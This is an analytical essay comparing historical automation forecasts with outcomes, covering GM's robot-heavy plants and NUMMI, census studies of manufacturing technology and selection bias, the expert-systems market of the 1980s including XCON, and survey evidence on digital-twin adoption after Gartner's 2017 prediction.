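GM's Detroit-Hamtramck assembly plant opened in 1985 with 2,000 programmable devices, 260 of them robots. A case study on the University of Texas at Austin's website, drawing on press reports from 1991, describes robots that smashed cars, dismembered one another, sprayed paint everywhere and fitted the wrong equipment. The automated carts kept breaking down. The computers monitoring the machines produced more data than workers had time to read, so workers didn't adjust the robots in time. A year after opening, the plant was running at half capacity.

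Some of these stories may have been exaggerated in retelling, but according to the Tuck School of Business account, new GM plants also ran at half capacity because of faults in their computer-integrated systems. A plant at half capacity has the same equipment and building costs but makes half as many cars, so the cost per car can rise even if every robot saves as much labour as its designers promised.

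GM went further at Saginaw, Michigan, where its Vanguard axle plant was supposed to run a night shift with no hourly workers. The plant had more than 50 robots, and GM planned to employ 42 hourly workers across the other two shifts. In tests in 1987, the plant switched from one axle design to another in less than ten minutes. But it never reached the goal of running unattended, and GM closed it in August 1992. Engineers transferred some of its techniques to other plants.

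A GM plant with many robots could still build good cars. Buick City, a complex of old factories at Flint that GM rebuilt in the 1980s, had 250 robots, almost as many as Hamtramck. Its managers and union leaders modelled it on Toyota City, with small inventories and frequent deliveries. Weber reports that it won a J.D. Power award in 1999 as the highest-quality car plant in the world, more than a decade after the rebuilding. GM ended car production at the site the same year.

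### The GM-Toyota plant at Fremont

GM's joint venture with Toyota at Fremont, California, relied on Toyota's way of organising work rather than on a big robot programme. GM had closed its own assembly plant there in 1982. Absenteeism had been about 25 percent, and productivity and quality were among the worst in the company. The joint venture, New United Motor Manufacturing (NUMMI), reopened the site in 1984 under Toyota's management. About 85 percent of the workers it hired had worked for GM at Fremont, and the same union represented them.

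In 1986 John Krafcik, a former quality engineer at NUMMI, measured the hours of work per car there and at three other plants. MacDuffie and Pil (2012) trace the much larger International Assembly Plant Study to this comparison. *The 'Learning Bureaucracy'* (Adler, 1992) reproduces the results, including figures adjusted for differences in the number of welds, welding automation, car size, optional equipment and workers' rest time.

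| Plant | Hours per car, unadjusted | Hours per car, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| GM, Framingham | 40.7 | 30.8 |
| GM, Fremont (1978) | 43.1 | 29.1 |
| GM-Toyota, Fremont (1986) | 20.8 | 19.6 |
| Toyota, Takaoka (Japan) | 18.0 | 18.0 |

(Adler's table prints the adjusted total for GM's old Fremont plant as 48.5, evidently a misprint, since the hourly and salaried parts add up to 29.1.)

The joint venture needed 52 percent fewer hours per car than GM had needed on the same site, or 33 percent fewer after adjusting for differences in the car, equipment and rest periods. Those differences account for 12.8 of the 22.3 hours between the two plants, more than half of the improvement. The other 9.5 hours are still a very large gain, and differences in welding automation cannot explain them.

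Toyota's management may not deserve credit for all 9.5 hours. Toyota had designed the car to be easy to build and had already worked out most of the production problems at Takaoka, and Krafcik's adjustments account for only some of that advantage. Workers also had good reason to fear losing their jobs again. Adler cites state data showing that 40 percent of the workers GM had laid off at Fremont were still unemployed at the end of 1983. George Nano, who chaired the union's bargaining committee, agreed that the closure had made workers more receptive, but said they would have gone back to their old habits under the old management. He pointed out that plenty of other plants had closed and laid people off without any such improvement.

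The work had changed a great deal. GM had employed 82 industrial engineers at Fremont to design jobs, but NUMMI had none because teams of workers timed their own tasks, wrote them down in great detail and kept revising them. Everyone Adler spoke to agreed that people were also working harder. Absenteeism averaged 2.5 percent in NUMMI's first four years.

### Automation and organisation in 62 car plants

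Hamtramck and Fremont make a neat story in which robots fail and good management succeeds. A larger sample gives robots more credit. MacDuffie and Krafcik analysed 62 plants around the world that made ordinary, high-volume cars. They measured automation as the share of direct welding, painting and assembly steps that machines did, and scored each plant on how closely it followed lean production. Dividing the plants at the average on both measures gives four groups:

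| | Traditional organisation | Lean organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 41 hours per car, 104 defects per 100 cars | 35 hours, 73 defects |
| More automated | 30 hours, 79 defects | 22 hours, 49 defects |

MacDuffie and Krafcik concluded that a lean system was necessary for using high levels of automation effectively, but their averages support a weaker claim. More automated plants needed 11 fewer hours per car than less automated ones under traditional organisation, and 13 fewer under lean organisation. Automation apparently saved nearly as much labour in traditional plants as in lean ones. It also made a larger difference to hours per car than lean organisation did, which was associated with a difference of 6 to 8 hours.

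However, hours per car overstate the benefits of automation because they reflect the labour that a robot saves but not the price of the robot. A plant can therefore look better in this table even if its costs have risen. Robert Lutz, who held senior posts at GM, Ford and Chrysler, said that GM's automated factories had replaced assembly workers with expensive technicians and huge capital costs.

Automation helped to distinguish decent plants from poor ones, but the best plants differed from the decent ones in how they were organised. Six plants, all Japanese-owned, combined very high productivity with very high quality. They had automated 36 percent of their direct steps, not much more than the 32 percent at plants with good productivity but poor quality. On the index of lean organisation, where 100 is the leanest, the six best plants averaged 82 and the others 35.

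### Why users look better than they are

All these comparisons of plants can greatly overstate the benefit of automation because of a selection effect. Well-run plants are more likely than badly run ones to have the money, skills and confidence to automate, and their productivity would have been above average anyway.

In a hypothetical group of 100 plants, half are well run and produce $60,000 of value per worker, and half are badly run and produce $50,000. A new technology raises productivity by 2 percent in any plant that uses it. Forty of the well-run plants and ten of the badly run ones adopt it.

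| | Well-run plants | Badly run plants | Average value per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 40 at $61,200 | 10 at $51,000 | $59,160 |
| Non-users | 10 at $60,000 | 40 at $50,000 | $52,000 |

The users are 13.8 percent more productive than the non-users, nearly seven times the real effect. A vendor could mislead customers by quoting that figure, even though it is accurate. Comparing the same plants before and after adoption gives the right answer here, because the users' average rose from $58,000 to $59,160, or 2 percent. This method works only if the well-run plants were not also improving faster for other reasons.

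### The American technology surveys

In 1988 and again in 1993, the US Census Bureau asked thousands of plants which of 17 computer-based technologies they used, including robots, flexible manufacturing systems, computer-aided design and factory networks. The surveys covered plants with at least 20 employees in metal products, machinery, electronics, transportation equipment and instruments. In *The Effect of Technology Use on Productivity Growth* (1996), McGuckin, Streitwieser and Doms linked the answers to census records of each plant's value added per employee.

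Plants that used the technologies were more productive in both years. In 1988, plants with 13 or more of the technologies produced about 24 percent more per employee than plants with none, and plants with 6 to 12 produced about 14 percent more. The gaps in 1993 were almost the same. These figures allow for differences in size, age, industry, region, capital per worker and the share of non-production staff.

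The advantage nearly disappeared when McGuckin and colleagues followed 1,708 plants that had answered both surveys. They sorted the plants into five classes by how many technologies they used. Productivity grew by an average of 11.2 percent in plants that moved up a class, 11.4 percent in those that stayed in the same class and 13.6 percent in those that moved down. Growth was fastest, at 21 percent, in plants that used none of the technologies in either year.

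McGuckin and colleagues' regressions allow a rough estimate of how much of the users' advantage was selection. Each additional technology went with about 1.5 percent higher productivity when they compared different plants in the same year, but only 0.2 percent, statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they compared the same plants over time. The latter figure rose to 0.7 percent when they also allowed for how productive and how automated each plant had been in 1988, though the evidence was still weak. These estimates imply that the technologies themselves account for between an eighth and a half of users' apparent advantage. They concluded that the link existed mainly because good performers were more likely to use advanced technologies.

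The true effect could be larger than that. Plants made reporting errors, which obscure changes over time much more than differences between plants. The follow-up covered only five years, and a plant that installed a system in 1992 might still have been training people to use it. The surveys also counted a technology as in use even if it affected a tiny part of the plant's output. Still, even poor data would probably have shown a gain of 40 to 70 percent, like the one the National Research Council reported.

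### Plants that gave technologies up

McGuckin and colleagues also found that plants often dropped technologies. Between the 1988 and 1993 surveys, the average plant added or dropped about four technologies but ended up with only half a technology more than it started with. A third of the plants reported fewer technologies in the second survey. Some of this turnover must be reporting error, but McGuckin and colleagues thought much of it was real, because plants had to try a technology to find out whether it suited them.

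Changes in adoption varied widely by type of equipment. The share of plants using computer-aided design rose from 39 to 59 percent, while the share with flexible manufacturing systems rose only from 10.7 to 12.7 percent. The share with automated guided vehicles, the carts that caused so much trouble at Hamtramck, fell from 1.5 to 1.1 percent. The share with reprogrammable robots, excluding simple machines that only pick up and place parts, fell from 5.7 to 4.8 percent. That share rose slightly in transportation equipment, which includes cars, but fell in the other four industries. This fits the earlier evidence that robot forecasts failed mainly outside the car industry.

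Forecasters of the period generally treated adoption as permanent, so their growth curves included firms that started using the equipment but none that stopped. If many firms stop, sales can stay strong for years while the number of plants using the equipment hardly changes, and a forecaster who adds up past sales will overestimate how much of it is still in use.

### More favourable evidence

Kelley (1994), in *Productivity and Information Technology*, found a clearer benefit in a narrower group of plants, surveying 584 plants in 21 industries that all cut metal parts by machine. Studying one process allowed Kelley to compare programmable machines with conventional ones doing similar jobs, instead of relating a count of 17 assorted technologies to a whole plant's output. The programmable machines were significantly more efficient, and their advantage was greater in plants with more experience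 of them and in plants with large volumes or frequent product changes.

In Kelley's study, plants got the most out of programmable machines when production workers did more of the programming. This agrees with the evidence from Seiko and the lean car plants, where the people working beside a machine could change what it did, and with the National Research Council's finding that training could determine how quickly firms benefited. But Kelley compared different plants rather than following the same plants over time, so selection may account for some of the advantage, because plants where machinists write programs are probably well managed in other ways too.

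The kind of technology may also affect productivity. In a 1995 Canadian study cited by McGuckin and colleagues, Johnson, Baldwin and Diverty separated equipment that replaces labour, such as robots and automated carts, from equipment that makes workers more effective, such as computer-aided design and networks. They found that plants adopted the second kind more widely, and their argument implies that it should also do more for productivity growth.

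The 1993 American survey offers some support for this. It recorded how many workstations or pieces of equipment each plant had, so McGuckin and colleagues could measure intensity of use as well as adoption. Plants with more design workstations or more communication and control equipment per employee were more productive, while plants with more fabricating and machining equipment per employee were not. That last result seems to conflict with Kelley's, but Kelley studied a single process and the survey covered five industry groups. Both studies compared different plants at one time, so good management could explain part of either result, for example if well-run plants buy more computers for their engineers.

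## Expert systems: the forecast market and the systems that stayed in use

Companies bought robots and flexible manufacturing systems for physical work, and expert systems for some of the thinking, such as checking an order, diagnosing a fault or scheduling a production line. In 1985 INPUT expected spending on artificial intelligence, most of it on expert systems, to grow by 50 percent a year, twice the rate it expected for factory automation as a whole. Nobody counted expert systems the way the trade association counted robots, so the evidence on what happened comes from vendors' income, a few small surveys and companies' own accounts.

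### XCON and its rules

Digital Equipment configured its VAX computers to each customer's specification, so someone had to turn every order into a complete list of parts that would work together. The company tried to write a conventional program for the job and failed, according to *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a Middlesex University teaching page. Digital then turned to John McDermott, who wrote the first version of XCON in 1978.

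A conventional program carries out steps in a sequence the programmer fixed in advance. McDermott instead wrote separate if-then rules. A simplified rule might add a controller if the order includes a disk drive and no controller has a free connection. XCON kept the order and everything it had worked out so far in a working memory. It looked for a rule whose conditions matched the memory's contents, applied it, stored the result and repeated the search until the memory held a full specification. Adding a controller, for example, could trigger another rule that found a slot for it. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy.

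Estimates of what this saved Digital range from $25 million a year, on the Middlesex page, to $40 million, in the blog post *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*. Both figures are second-hand and presumably came from Digital. The post also quotes McDermott's assessment that the system saved more each year than it had cost to build and maintain over its whole life.

XCON needed constant maintenance because Digital kept changing its products. Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital developed a new rule language for its successor. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist involved in two of the leading vendors, put the cost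 of maintenance at $2.7 million a year in 1987 dollars. He gave the figure at a meeting of the field's pioneers, which the Computer History Museum transcribed in *AI: Expert Systems Pioneer Meeting* (2018).

If these figures are roughly right, XCON saved between 9 and 15 times what it cost to maintain, and McDermott's assessment is believable. But a smaller computer maker might have benefited much less, because savings depend on how many orders a company handles, while upkeep depends on how often its products change. A company with a product range as complicated as Digital's but a tenth of the orders would have saved $2.5 million to $4 million and had to change as many rules, so it would have done little better than break even.

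Most expert systems were much smaller than XCON. *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's survey of British companies in the second half of the 1980s, found that a typical system took between three months and two years of one person's work. A "knowledge engineer" usually wrote the rules alongside the expert, who could read and correct them. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins thought maintaining these rules was a serious responsibility, but far less of a burden than maintaining a large program in COBOL, the standard business programming language of the time.

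### What the forecasts counted

INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) divided the market into three parts:

| | 1985 | 1990 forecast | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system applications | $55 million | $455 million | 53% |
| Tools for building expert systems, and AI programming languages | $20 million | $230 million | 63% |
| Natural language systems | $40 million | $200 million | 38% |
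| **Total** | **$115 million** | **$885 million** | **50%** |

INPUT's forecast for expert systems themselves was $685 million, excluding natural language systems, which let people question a database in ordinary English. INPUT included custom development, much of it for the Defense Department, but left out robots, machine vision and computers sold without specialised software. It based the forecast largely on interviews with vendors, many of whom hoped that rising demand would make them profitable that year. It also warned that buyers were confused about the technology, that few people were trained to write the rules, and that maintenance costs could make some systems uneconomical.

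*Using expert systems in industrial marketing* (Stevenson, Plath and Bush, 1991) gives a much larger market forecast of $4 billion, which it describes as American corporations' spending on expert systems in 1990. The article uses the future tense even though it appeared a year later. Its definition of the market is much less clear than INPUT's, because corporate spending could include almost anything, even computers and the salaries of a company's own programmers.

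The London consultancy Ovum made its forecast after the first wave of enthusiasm had ended. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988) described 1987 and 1988 as a terrible period for the business. The four American start-ups that had once led it had all lost money and cut staff. Symbolics, which sold expensive workstations for AI programmers and had become the field's largest company, was also in serious trouble. Even so, Ovum expected a second wave, with growth of more than 30 percent a year "well into the 1990s".

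### Sales in 1990

The best estimate, based on figures for the years on either side, is that vendors probably earned between $115 million and $141 million in 1990. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), an issue of a newsletter edited by Paul Harmon, put American tool vendors' income, including consulting, at $87.8 million in 1988 and $104.7 million in 1989. It projected about $141 million for 1990. (The newsletter prints a total of $131.1 million, but its parts add up to $141.1 million.) The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* put North American vendors' expert-system sales and licence fees at $150 million for 1993. Steady growth between the 1989 and 1993 figures would give $115 million for 1990.

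The lower end is more likely, because the newsletter's projections had been too high before. For 1989 it projected sales of 7,000 mid-priced tools and 400 mainframe tools, but vendors sold about 4,500 and 237. The outcome ratios were 0.64 and 0.59, even though people who followed the market closely had made the forecasts only a year ahead. The newsletter scored eight of its eleven predictions for 1989 as right and another as mostly right. Most of these predictions, such as the one that several new specialised tools would appear, had no numbers.

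Vendors' income leaves out the systems that companies built for themselves. For 1993 the Commerce Department estimated these at $171 million, and added about $30 million for packaged systems and components inside other products. Including vendors' sales, the total came to about $350 million, or 2.3 times vendors' sales alone. At the same ratio, the 1990 total would be $270 million to $330 million.

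Hardware spending is harder to include. INPUT noted in 1985 that the most expensive development packages cost up to $80,000, plus $30,000 for a workstation to run them. Adding hardware in that proportion to all spending, including staff time, gives a total of $370 million to $450 million, but this probably overstates hardware spending.

| What the 1990 total includes | Estimate | Outcome ratio, INPUT's $685 million | Outcome ratio, $4 billion |
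|---|---|---|---|
| Tool vendors' sales and consulting | $115–141 million | 0.17–0.21 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Also packaged systems and in-house development | $270–330 million | 0.39–0.48 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Also hardware | $370–450 million | 0.54–0.66 | 0.09–0.11 |

INPUT's score is more than three times better in the bottom row than in the top one, although the forecast is the same. The fairest comparison is probably somewhere between the first two rows. The bottom row overstates the forecast's accuracy because it counts in-house work, which INPUT's definition seems to exclude, and ordinary hardware, which it explicitly excludes. The top row understates the forecast's accuracy because it omits general software firms' work, which the newsletter put at over $20 million, and military contracts that the newsletter said it had probably missed. Ovum's estimates of vendors' income were also about twice the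 newsletter's, and the newsletter suggested that this was partly because Ovum had ignored discounts. A ratio of about 0.3 is a reasonable guess, a little worse than the middling forecasts for robots.

Even in 1993, North American spending on expert systems, including in-house work, was only about half of what INPUT had expected for 1990, so a delay of a few years does not explain the forecast's error.

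The forecast that American companies would spend $4 billion on expert systems in 1990 was too high under any definition. For the forecast to be right, hardware would have had to cost about twelve times as much as all the software and labour combined. The Commerce Department estimated the world market for all AI software at $900 million in 1993, less than a quarter of the 1990 forecast for American spending on expert systems alone.

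Ovum's more modest forecast was also too high, at least for the United States. The growth it predicted, 30 percent a year, would have made the market 3.7 times as large in 1993 as in 1988. According to the Commerce Department, vendors' revenue from AI "more than doubled" over those years, and the estimates for expert systems alone imply growth of about 11 percent a year. By either measure, the 1993 market was probably about half the size Ovum's growth rate implied.

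### Why the vendors declined

Vendors lost money while their sales were growing. The Commerce Department reviewed four publicly traded AI companies and found they lost $106 million between 1988 and 1993 on revenue of $473 million. Dozens of vendors entered and left the business. By 1993 only one had annual sales of more than $40 million.

At the Computer History Museum meeting in 2018, Brad Allen of the vendor Inference recalled that his company's revenue reached $1 million a month almost as soon as it shipped its product. He called this an illusion. The buyers were early adopters, encouraged by heavy government funding. After trying the software, many decided it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. Feigenbaum said that vendors could sell to research groups but not to the departments that ran a company's main computers. At Shell, the head of one such department thought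 Feigenbaum was crazy to suggest installing Lisp, the programming language that many expert systems needed.

The pioneers disagreed about whether there had ever been a large market for expert systems. Harmon thought not, and pointed out that companies had not come looking for them in the decades since. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, blamed the products instead. He said customers usually began by turning off the most powerful features because they couldn't understand them. Burton Grad, who chaired the session, compared expert systems with relational databases, another complicated product that start-ups sold to large companies in the 1980s. Individual database companies had failed too, but the database industry had become enormous.

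Evidence from customers partly supports Harmon. In the first half of 1989, INPUT interviewed 40 users, mostly in finance, the industry it had expected to take off in 1986 or 1987. White (1989) reported in *Artificial Intelligence Markets* that 43 percent of their applications were in production and the rest were still in development. Even "production" often meant testing, and White described the users' future plans as "uncertain". The buyers' answers were much less encouraging than those INPUT had received in 1985, when it mostly asked sellers how the market would grow.

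British experience was similar. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins chose organisations because they were likely to have interesting experience, yet even the most advanced had only 8 to 12 systems in operation, and some famous organisations had none. A later survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, also found that British organisations made very little use of expert systems, and often used them for routine tasks.

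### How many systems lasted

Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, examined what happened to systems that companies had finished. He started with a catalogue of commercial applications compiled in 1987, traced an important subset by telephone, and gathered detailed information about each. By 1992, companies had abandoned most of the systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third were still thriving.

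If the losses were spread evenly over the five years, companies stopped using about a fifth of their remaining systems each year. At that rate, a company with 200 expert systems would have to build 40 new ones a year to keep the same number in use. The chemical company Du Pont had 200 in the late 1980s and expected to have 2,000 by 1990, according to Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*. The newsletter's estimate for the United States at the start of 1990 was several hundred large or mid-sized systems and several thousand smaller ones.

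Gill found that companies abandoned the systems mainly for managerial reasons. Users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company mishandled the move from development to maintenance, or the company's priorities changed. Most of the abandoned systems had not fallen short of their technical or economic goals.

This is some of the best evidence on expert systems, because Gill followed particular systems instead of relying on announcements. It probably understates how often projects failed, since a catalogue of commercial applications leaves out projects that never produced a system. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 1988 that too many projects still ended without a useful working system. But the systems in the catalogue were among the earliest, and later systems that companies built with cheaper and more conventional tools may have lasted longer.

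Managerial and economic reasons are hard to separate fully. A system that stops working properly when its author leaves is expensive to own, because the company has to keep that person or train a replacement. Digital could afford a training programme and a permanent maintenance group for XCON, but a department with one small system could not. Telephone survey respondents may also prefer to blame a reorganisation rather than admit that their system was never worth much. Still, Gill's finding is evidence against the simplest explanation, that expert systems did not work.

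### The case for expert systems

There is plenty of evidence that some expert systems worked very well. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours, minutes or seconds. Johnson and colleagues reported that the French bank Banque Hervet cut the time to decide on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. The Japanese house manufacturer Sekisui Heim invested about $3.5 million in the technology and estimated that it was saving about $8 million a year, according to Stanford University News Service's *Japan's use of artificial intelligence equals U.S*.

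General Motors, which had so much trouble with its robots, seems to have had more success with an expert system in its finance arm. Two specialists there could spot signs of fraud or bad management in car dealers' books, but they could not keep up with the volume. The vendor Teknowledge helped turn their knowledge into a program. Shortly before testing began, a dealer went bankrupt at a cost of $8 million. The team ran the unfinished program on the dealer's old accounts and found that it would have caught the problem about a year before the bankruptcy, according to Denny Brown, who had worked at Teknowledge. A case that has already gone wrong is an easy test, and Brown did not mention how many healthy dealers the program would have flagged. But the story shows that expert systems had the best chance of paying off on narrow tasks that few people could do and where mistakes were very expensive.

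Published successes are a poor guide to the average system, because companies rarely publicise the ones that disappoint them. Such reports also go out of date quickly. If the 440 systems lasted no longer than Gill's, their owners had dropped many of them by the time the survey appeared. A large cut in the time for one task may also save little overall. A loan decision that takes an hour and a half instead of ten days does not necessarily take less work, since the file may have spent most of those ten days waiting on desks.

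A better argument for expert systems is that market figures missed much of their later use. At one of Feigenbaum's tutorials in the mid-1980s, staff from the database company Oracle concluded that they could put rules inside their own product. Several old expert-system vendors later sold "business rules" software, which applies a company's written procedures automatically. Harmon said that the bank Wells Fargo once had a team of 300 working on such rules. These rules were easier to collect than an expert's knowledge because they were already written in manuals.

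In 1988, Johnson and colleagues attributed the prediction of this outcome to pessimists, who expected ordinary programming tools to absorb expert systems as "little more than an optional extra". The pessimists predicted the market more accurately than Ovum did. But customers could still benefit from the technology after it was absorbed. When rules become a database feature, spending on expert systems falls even if more companies use rules.

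### What expert systems could have done for productivity

No census measured the effect of expert systems on productivity. The Commerce Department wrote that good AI systems often raised productivity tenfold or more. But it also wrote that their value was "difficult to quantify" and that the statistics on AI were too poor to guide policy.

The department also reported that 70 to 80 percent of the 500 largest American companies used AI in some way, but most must have used it very little. North American organisations spent about $600 million on AI of all kinds in 1993. Even if those 350 to 400 companies had accounted for all of it, they would have spent an average of less than $2 million each, and their actual share was smaller because the largest single user was the Defense Department.

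A rough calculation suggests that expert systems could plausibly have saved American organisations at most about $4 billion a year by 1990, or 0.07 percent of an economy of about $6 trillion. It assumes that organisations spent $300 million a year on the systems for six years, which is probably too much because the market was smaller at the start. It also assumes that every system did as well as Sekisui Heim's, which saved about $2.30 a year for each dollar invested. Spread over the six years, the saving amounts to roughly 0.01 percentage points of productivity growth a year. If only a third of the systems stayed in use, as in Gill's survey, the total saving falls to about 0.02 percent of the economy.

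These savings are far too small to show up in national statistics, even assuming that the average system saved as much as a highly successful one. The calculation leaves out the value of better decisions that did not reduce costs, and it covers only the period before most of the rules moved into ordinary software. The rules could have contributed much more after that, but nobody can separate their contribution from that of the databases and business programs that contain them.

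## Digital twins and connected factories: stated plans and measured adoption

Few statistics exist on expert systems, but market researchers have surveyed companies about digital twins many times since 2017. Their estimates of the share that use them range from one in ten to three in four, partly because people disagree about what a digital twin is and often count plans as use.

The forecasts were part of a wider enthusiasm in the 2010s for connecting machines to the internet. General Electric called the idea the "Industrial Internet", according to the technology website i-SCOOP, which dates the growing interest in digital twins to 2014–2016. German companies and officials called it Industrie 4.0, meaning a fourth industrial revolution after steam power, mass production and computers.

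### Gartner's forecast for 2021

In late 2017, Gartner named digital twins among its top ten technology trends for 2018. It predicted that half of large industrial companies would use them by 2021 (Dubois, 2017, *What Is Digital Twinning?*). *Embrace the digital twin in manufacturing*, a marketing article by Siemens, which sells the software, adds that Gartner expected these companies to become 10 percent more effective. It also says that large companies were starting with pilot projects.

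*The IoT industry is a twofold process*, an article from Hannover Messe, the organisers of Germany's main industrial trade fair, gives a more demanding version of the forecast, in which half of major industrial companies would have digital models of "complete value chains" by 2021. A company with a digital twin of one pump would count towards the forecast as Dubois reported it, but not towards this version.

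The 10 percent gain is even harder to interpret, because "effectiveness" could mean output per hour, machine running time, costs or several other things. Such measures can change by very different amounts, as happened at the aircraft plant in Augsburg.

In March 2018 Gartner predicted that by 2020 at least half of manufacturers with annual revenue above $5 billion would have launched at least one digital twin initiative. This prediction was easy to fulfil, since a company can launch an initiative and never finish it. Gartner also expected the number of users among the 202 organisations in its survey to triple by 2022. It did not publish how many were already users, only that 48 percent were using digital twins or planned to during 2018. The number could triple only if no more than a third of the organisations already used them, so at least 15 of the 48 percentage points must have been organisations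 that were still planning to.

### How plans became a breakthrough

In July and August 2018, Gartner found that 13 percent of the organisations it surveyed used digital twins and another 62 percent were setting them up or planning to within a year. Its February 2019 headline combined the two groups into a single figure of 75 percent. If every organisation had carried out its plans on time, use would have risen nearly sixfold by the summer of 2019.

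Gartner analyst Benoit Lheureux said that companies might reach the two-thirds adoption Gartner had predicted for 2022 "within a year". Gartner attributed the "rapid growth in adoption" partly to vendors' "extensive marketing and education".

The survey also did not represent industry as a whole. It covered only organisations with more than $50 million in annual revenue that planned to have at least one use of connected devices by 2019. It therefore excluded companies with no interest in the technology but included some that had not yet connected anything.

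Trade publications made digital twins sound slightly more established than Gartner's figures indicated. The Dutch-language IT magazine Computable wrote that the breakthrough of the digital twin seemed to be a fact. Assembly's *Digital Twins Enter the Mainstream* began by saying that more manufacturers were investing in the technology, though Gartner had surveyed many kinds of organisation. Hannover Messe's *Digital twins entering mainstream use* (2019) suggested that 2019 could be a turning point. It also said that respondents had at least one active connected-device project, although organisations that were only planning one had also qualified for the survey.

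McKendrick (2022), in *Digital Twins Now in Use at One in Five Factories, Survey Finds*, reported figures from the consultancy PwC showing that about one in ten companies had fully functioning digital twins and about as many were developing them. The headline counts both groups as users. PwC also found that 64 percent of companies were at an early stage of their digital transformation, although companies worldwide were investing $1.1 trillion a year in digital factories.

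### Adoption in Germany

The best evidence of change over time comes from Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, which has repeatedly surveyed manufacturers with at least 100 employees. In its *Digitale Zwillinge* (2025), 48 percent of 552 companies said they used digital twins in production, up from 33 percent in 2022. In Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026), the share was 45 percent of 555 companies. The fall is within the survey's margin of error of 4 percentage points, so use may have fallen slightly, levelled off or risen.

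These figures are high for a fairly new technology, but adoption was slower than Gartner expected. The German share rose by about 5 percentage points a year between 2022 and 2025. Gartner's forecast implied a rise of about 12 points a year, from 13 percent of companies in mid-2018 to two-thirds by the end of 2022.

Bitkom's older surveys on Industry 4.0 as a whole allow a rough check on whether companies carry out their plans. In early 2020, 59 percent of German manufacturers used Industry 4.0 applications and another 22 percent had concrete plans to (New Business, 2021). If all the companies with plans had followed through, the total would have reached 81 percent. Five years later it was 71 percent (Bitkom, 2025), so the increase was about half of what the plans implied. Bitkom did not track the same companies over time, so it is impossible to say which ones changed their minds.

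In the 2026 survey, 97 percent of companies were counted as using Industry 4.0. The share is very unlikely to have risen by 26 points in a year when 58 percent of companies said the weak economy would slow their digitalisation. The figure includes any company using at least one item from a long list that includes 3D printing, virtual reality, private 5G networks and artificial intelligence. More companies will recognise something they use in a list than will say yes to a general question about Industry 4.0.

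Counts of users are also a poor measure of how intensively companies use a technology. In the 2026 survey, only 3 percent of companies considered themselves leaders in digital twins, and another 20 percent thought they were ahead of most. Sixty percent called themselves latecomers, and 14 percent thought they had missed their chance altogether. Since 45 percent of companies used digital twins, at least some users must have thought they were behind. In the same survey, 6 percent said they used humanoid robots in production. That is surprisingly high for early 2026 and suggests that some managers count trials as use.

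Companies also reported basic obstacles. In Bitkom's *Mangelnde IT-Infrastruktur und Daten bremsen Einsatz digitaler Zwillinge* (2026), 57 percent thought that the necessary data were missing, and 48 percent thought that digital twins often failed because of inadequate computer systems. These problems resemble those of factories in 1985, whose machines could not exchange data, though some of the data missing in 2026 may never have been collected.

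### What official surveys measure

National statistics offices do not treat digital twins as a separate category in their main technology surveys. These offices would be a better source than trade associations and consultancies, because they survey far more companies and have nothing to sell. *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms* describes a Census Bureau survey that covered more than 850,000 American firms in 2018 and asked about artificial intelligence, cloud computing, robotics and the digitisation of business information. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, uses its business survey to track four of the EU's official digital targets, which concern artificial intelligence, cloud computing, data analytics and a general index of digital intensity.

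Statistics Canada's *Survey of Advanced Technology, 2022* (2023) comes closest to measuring adoption of digital twins. It asked some 13,300 enterprises about 50 technologies in 15 groups. None of the groups is named after digital twins, and a company with one might have reported it under connected devices, design software or business intelligence. Three-quarters of manufacturers used at least one advanced technology, but the survey counted customer relationship management software, which was one of the most widely used technologies on the list.

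The Canadian results suggest that an official count of digital twins would be lower than Bitkom's. In 2022, 3.1 percent of Canadian enterprises used artificial intelligence, while 40 percent of German manufacturers told Bitkom in 2026 that they used it in production. Some of this gap reflects four years of rapid progress in AI. Much of the rest probably arises because Statistics Canada included small companies and industries such as retail and farming.

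Canadian companies were also unsure of the benefits. About 41 percent of those that used no advanced technology said low returns or long payback periods were a major obstacle, as did 39 percent of those that used it. Users were more likely than non-users to have trouble working out how new technologies would help their business (40 percent versus 30 percent). This may be because only companies that have tried a technology find out how hard its benefits are to measure.

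### Scoring "half by 2021"

Gartner's forecast gives a date and a quantity, but no stable definition of a digital twin. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, use a strict definition in *Foundational Research Gaps and Future Directions for Digital Twins* (2024). Under that definition, a digital twin needs a two-way link, in which data from the real object update the model and the model guides decisions about the object. A simulation that an engineer runs once to plan a production line would not qualify.

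Thomas (2024), in *Economics of Digital Twins*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a looser definition that includes design models that receive no live data. Thomas notes that ordinary modelling is hard to separate from a digital twin, and that people often use the term for what others would call modelling or data tracking. In its published question, Bitkom asks only whether a company already uses digital twins in production, so each phone respondent decides what counts as one.

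The outcome ratio therefore depends heavily on which survey is used:

| Source | What it counts | Share of companies | Outcome ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC's 2022 survey, reported by McKendrick | Fully functioning digital twins | about 10% | 0.2 |
| Bitkom, 2022 | Any use in production, German manufacturers with 100 or more employees | 33% | 0.66 |
| Argolini and colleagues (2023), cited by Thomas | Adoption in "advanced industries" | 75% | 1.5 |

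None of these surveys covers exactly the companies in Gartner's forecast, and all of them came after 2021, which gives the forecast extra time to come true. Bitkom's sample includes many medium-sized firms, and large firms usually adopt new technology first. Half of Germany's largest manufacturers might therefore have had a digital twin by 2022, even though only a third of the whole sample did. Use across the whole sample reached about half in 2025, around four years after Gartner's target date of 2021.

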